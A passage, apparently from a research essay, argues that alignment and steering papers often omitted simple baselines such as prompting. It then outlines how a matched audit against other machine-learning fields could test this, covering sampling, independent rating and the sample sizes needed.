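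Researchers in recommendation, metric learning and language modelling neglected baselines even though they did not rely on case studies or claim to seek understanding, so general causes such as unequal tuning and rewards for outperforming earlier methods can produce weak baselines on their own. These fields provide much less evidence that general causes lead researchers to omit the obvious alternative entirely, as several steering papers did. A missing baseline may be easier to notice than a badly tuned one when every paper reports a table of scores on shared data. Alignment's lack of such tables could therefore help explain why its baselines were missing rather than merely weak, even if the incentives were the same.

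### What a matched audit would need

Testing that idea would require an audit that applies the same rules to alignment papers and to papers from another field, and nobody appears to have published one. The closest is *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), which assesses whether ten papers, including those by Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues, state the assumptions behind their causal claims. It doesn't assess which baselines they use. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked whether explainability papers compared their methods with existing explanation methods, which a paper could do without testing a simple baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, discusses whether people could do safety tasks just as well without interpretability, but doesn't count how often papers made that comparison.

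A matched audit would start with a random sample of papers that propose a way to detect or change a language model's behaviour. The sample would have to include forum posts and company reports, because the prominent steering papers without a prompting baseline first appeared outside conferences. The comparison group could be papers from the same years on a related topic, such as new ways to fine-tune language models, so that researchers in both groups had access to similar models and prompts.

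The auditors would then need to judge each experiment separately, because some papers, such as Li and colleagues', test a prompt in one experiment but not in others. For each one, they would record the claim it was meant to support, which simple baselines were relevant to that claim and available at the time, and whether each baseline was missing, weak or adequate.

At least two people should make these judgements independently, without knowing which method won in later tests, and report how often they agreed. They would also have to rerun some of the baselines, because it is often impossible to tell from a paper's text whether a baseline was weak. Ellington and colleagues' automatic approach could reduce this work for methods that classify text, though someone would still have to check that the baselines were simple.

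Comparing alignment papers with papers from other machine learning fields would require larger samples than most earlier audits used. If 60% of alignment papers and 40% of the others lacked a simple baseline, auditors would need about 95 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Yang and Wang's estimate of 29%, based on only 28 papers, had a margin of error from 13% to 49%.
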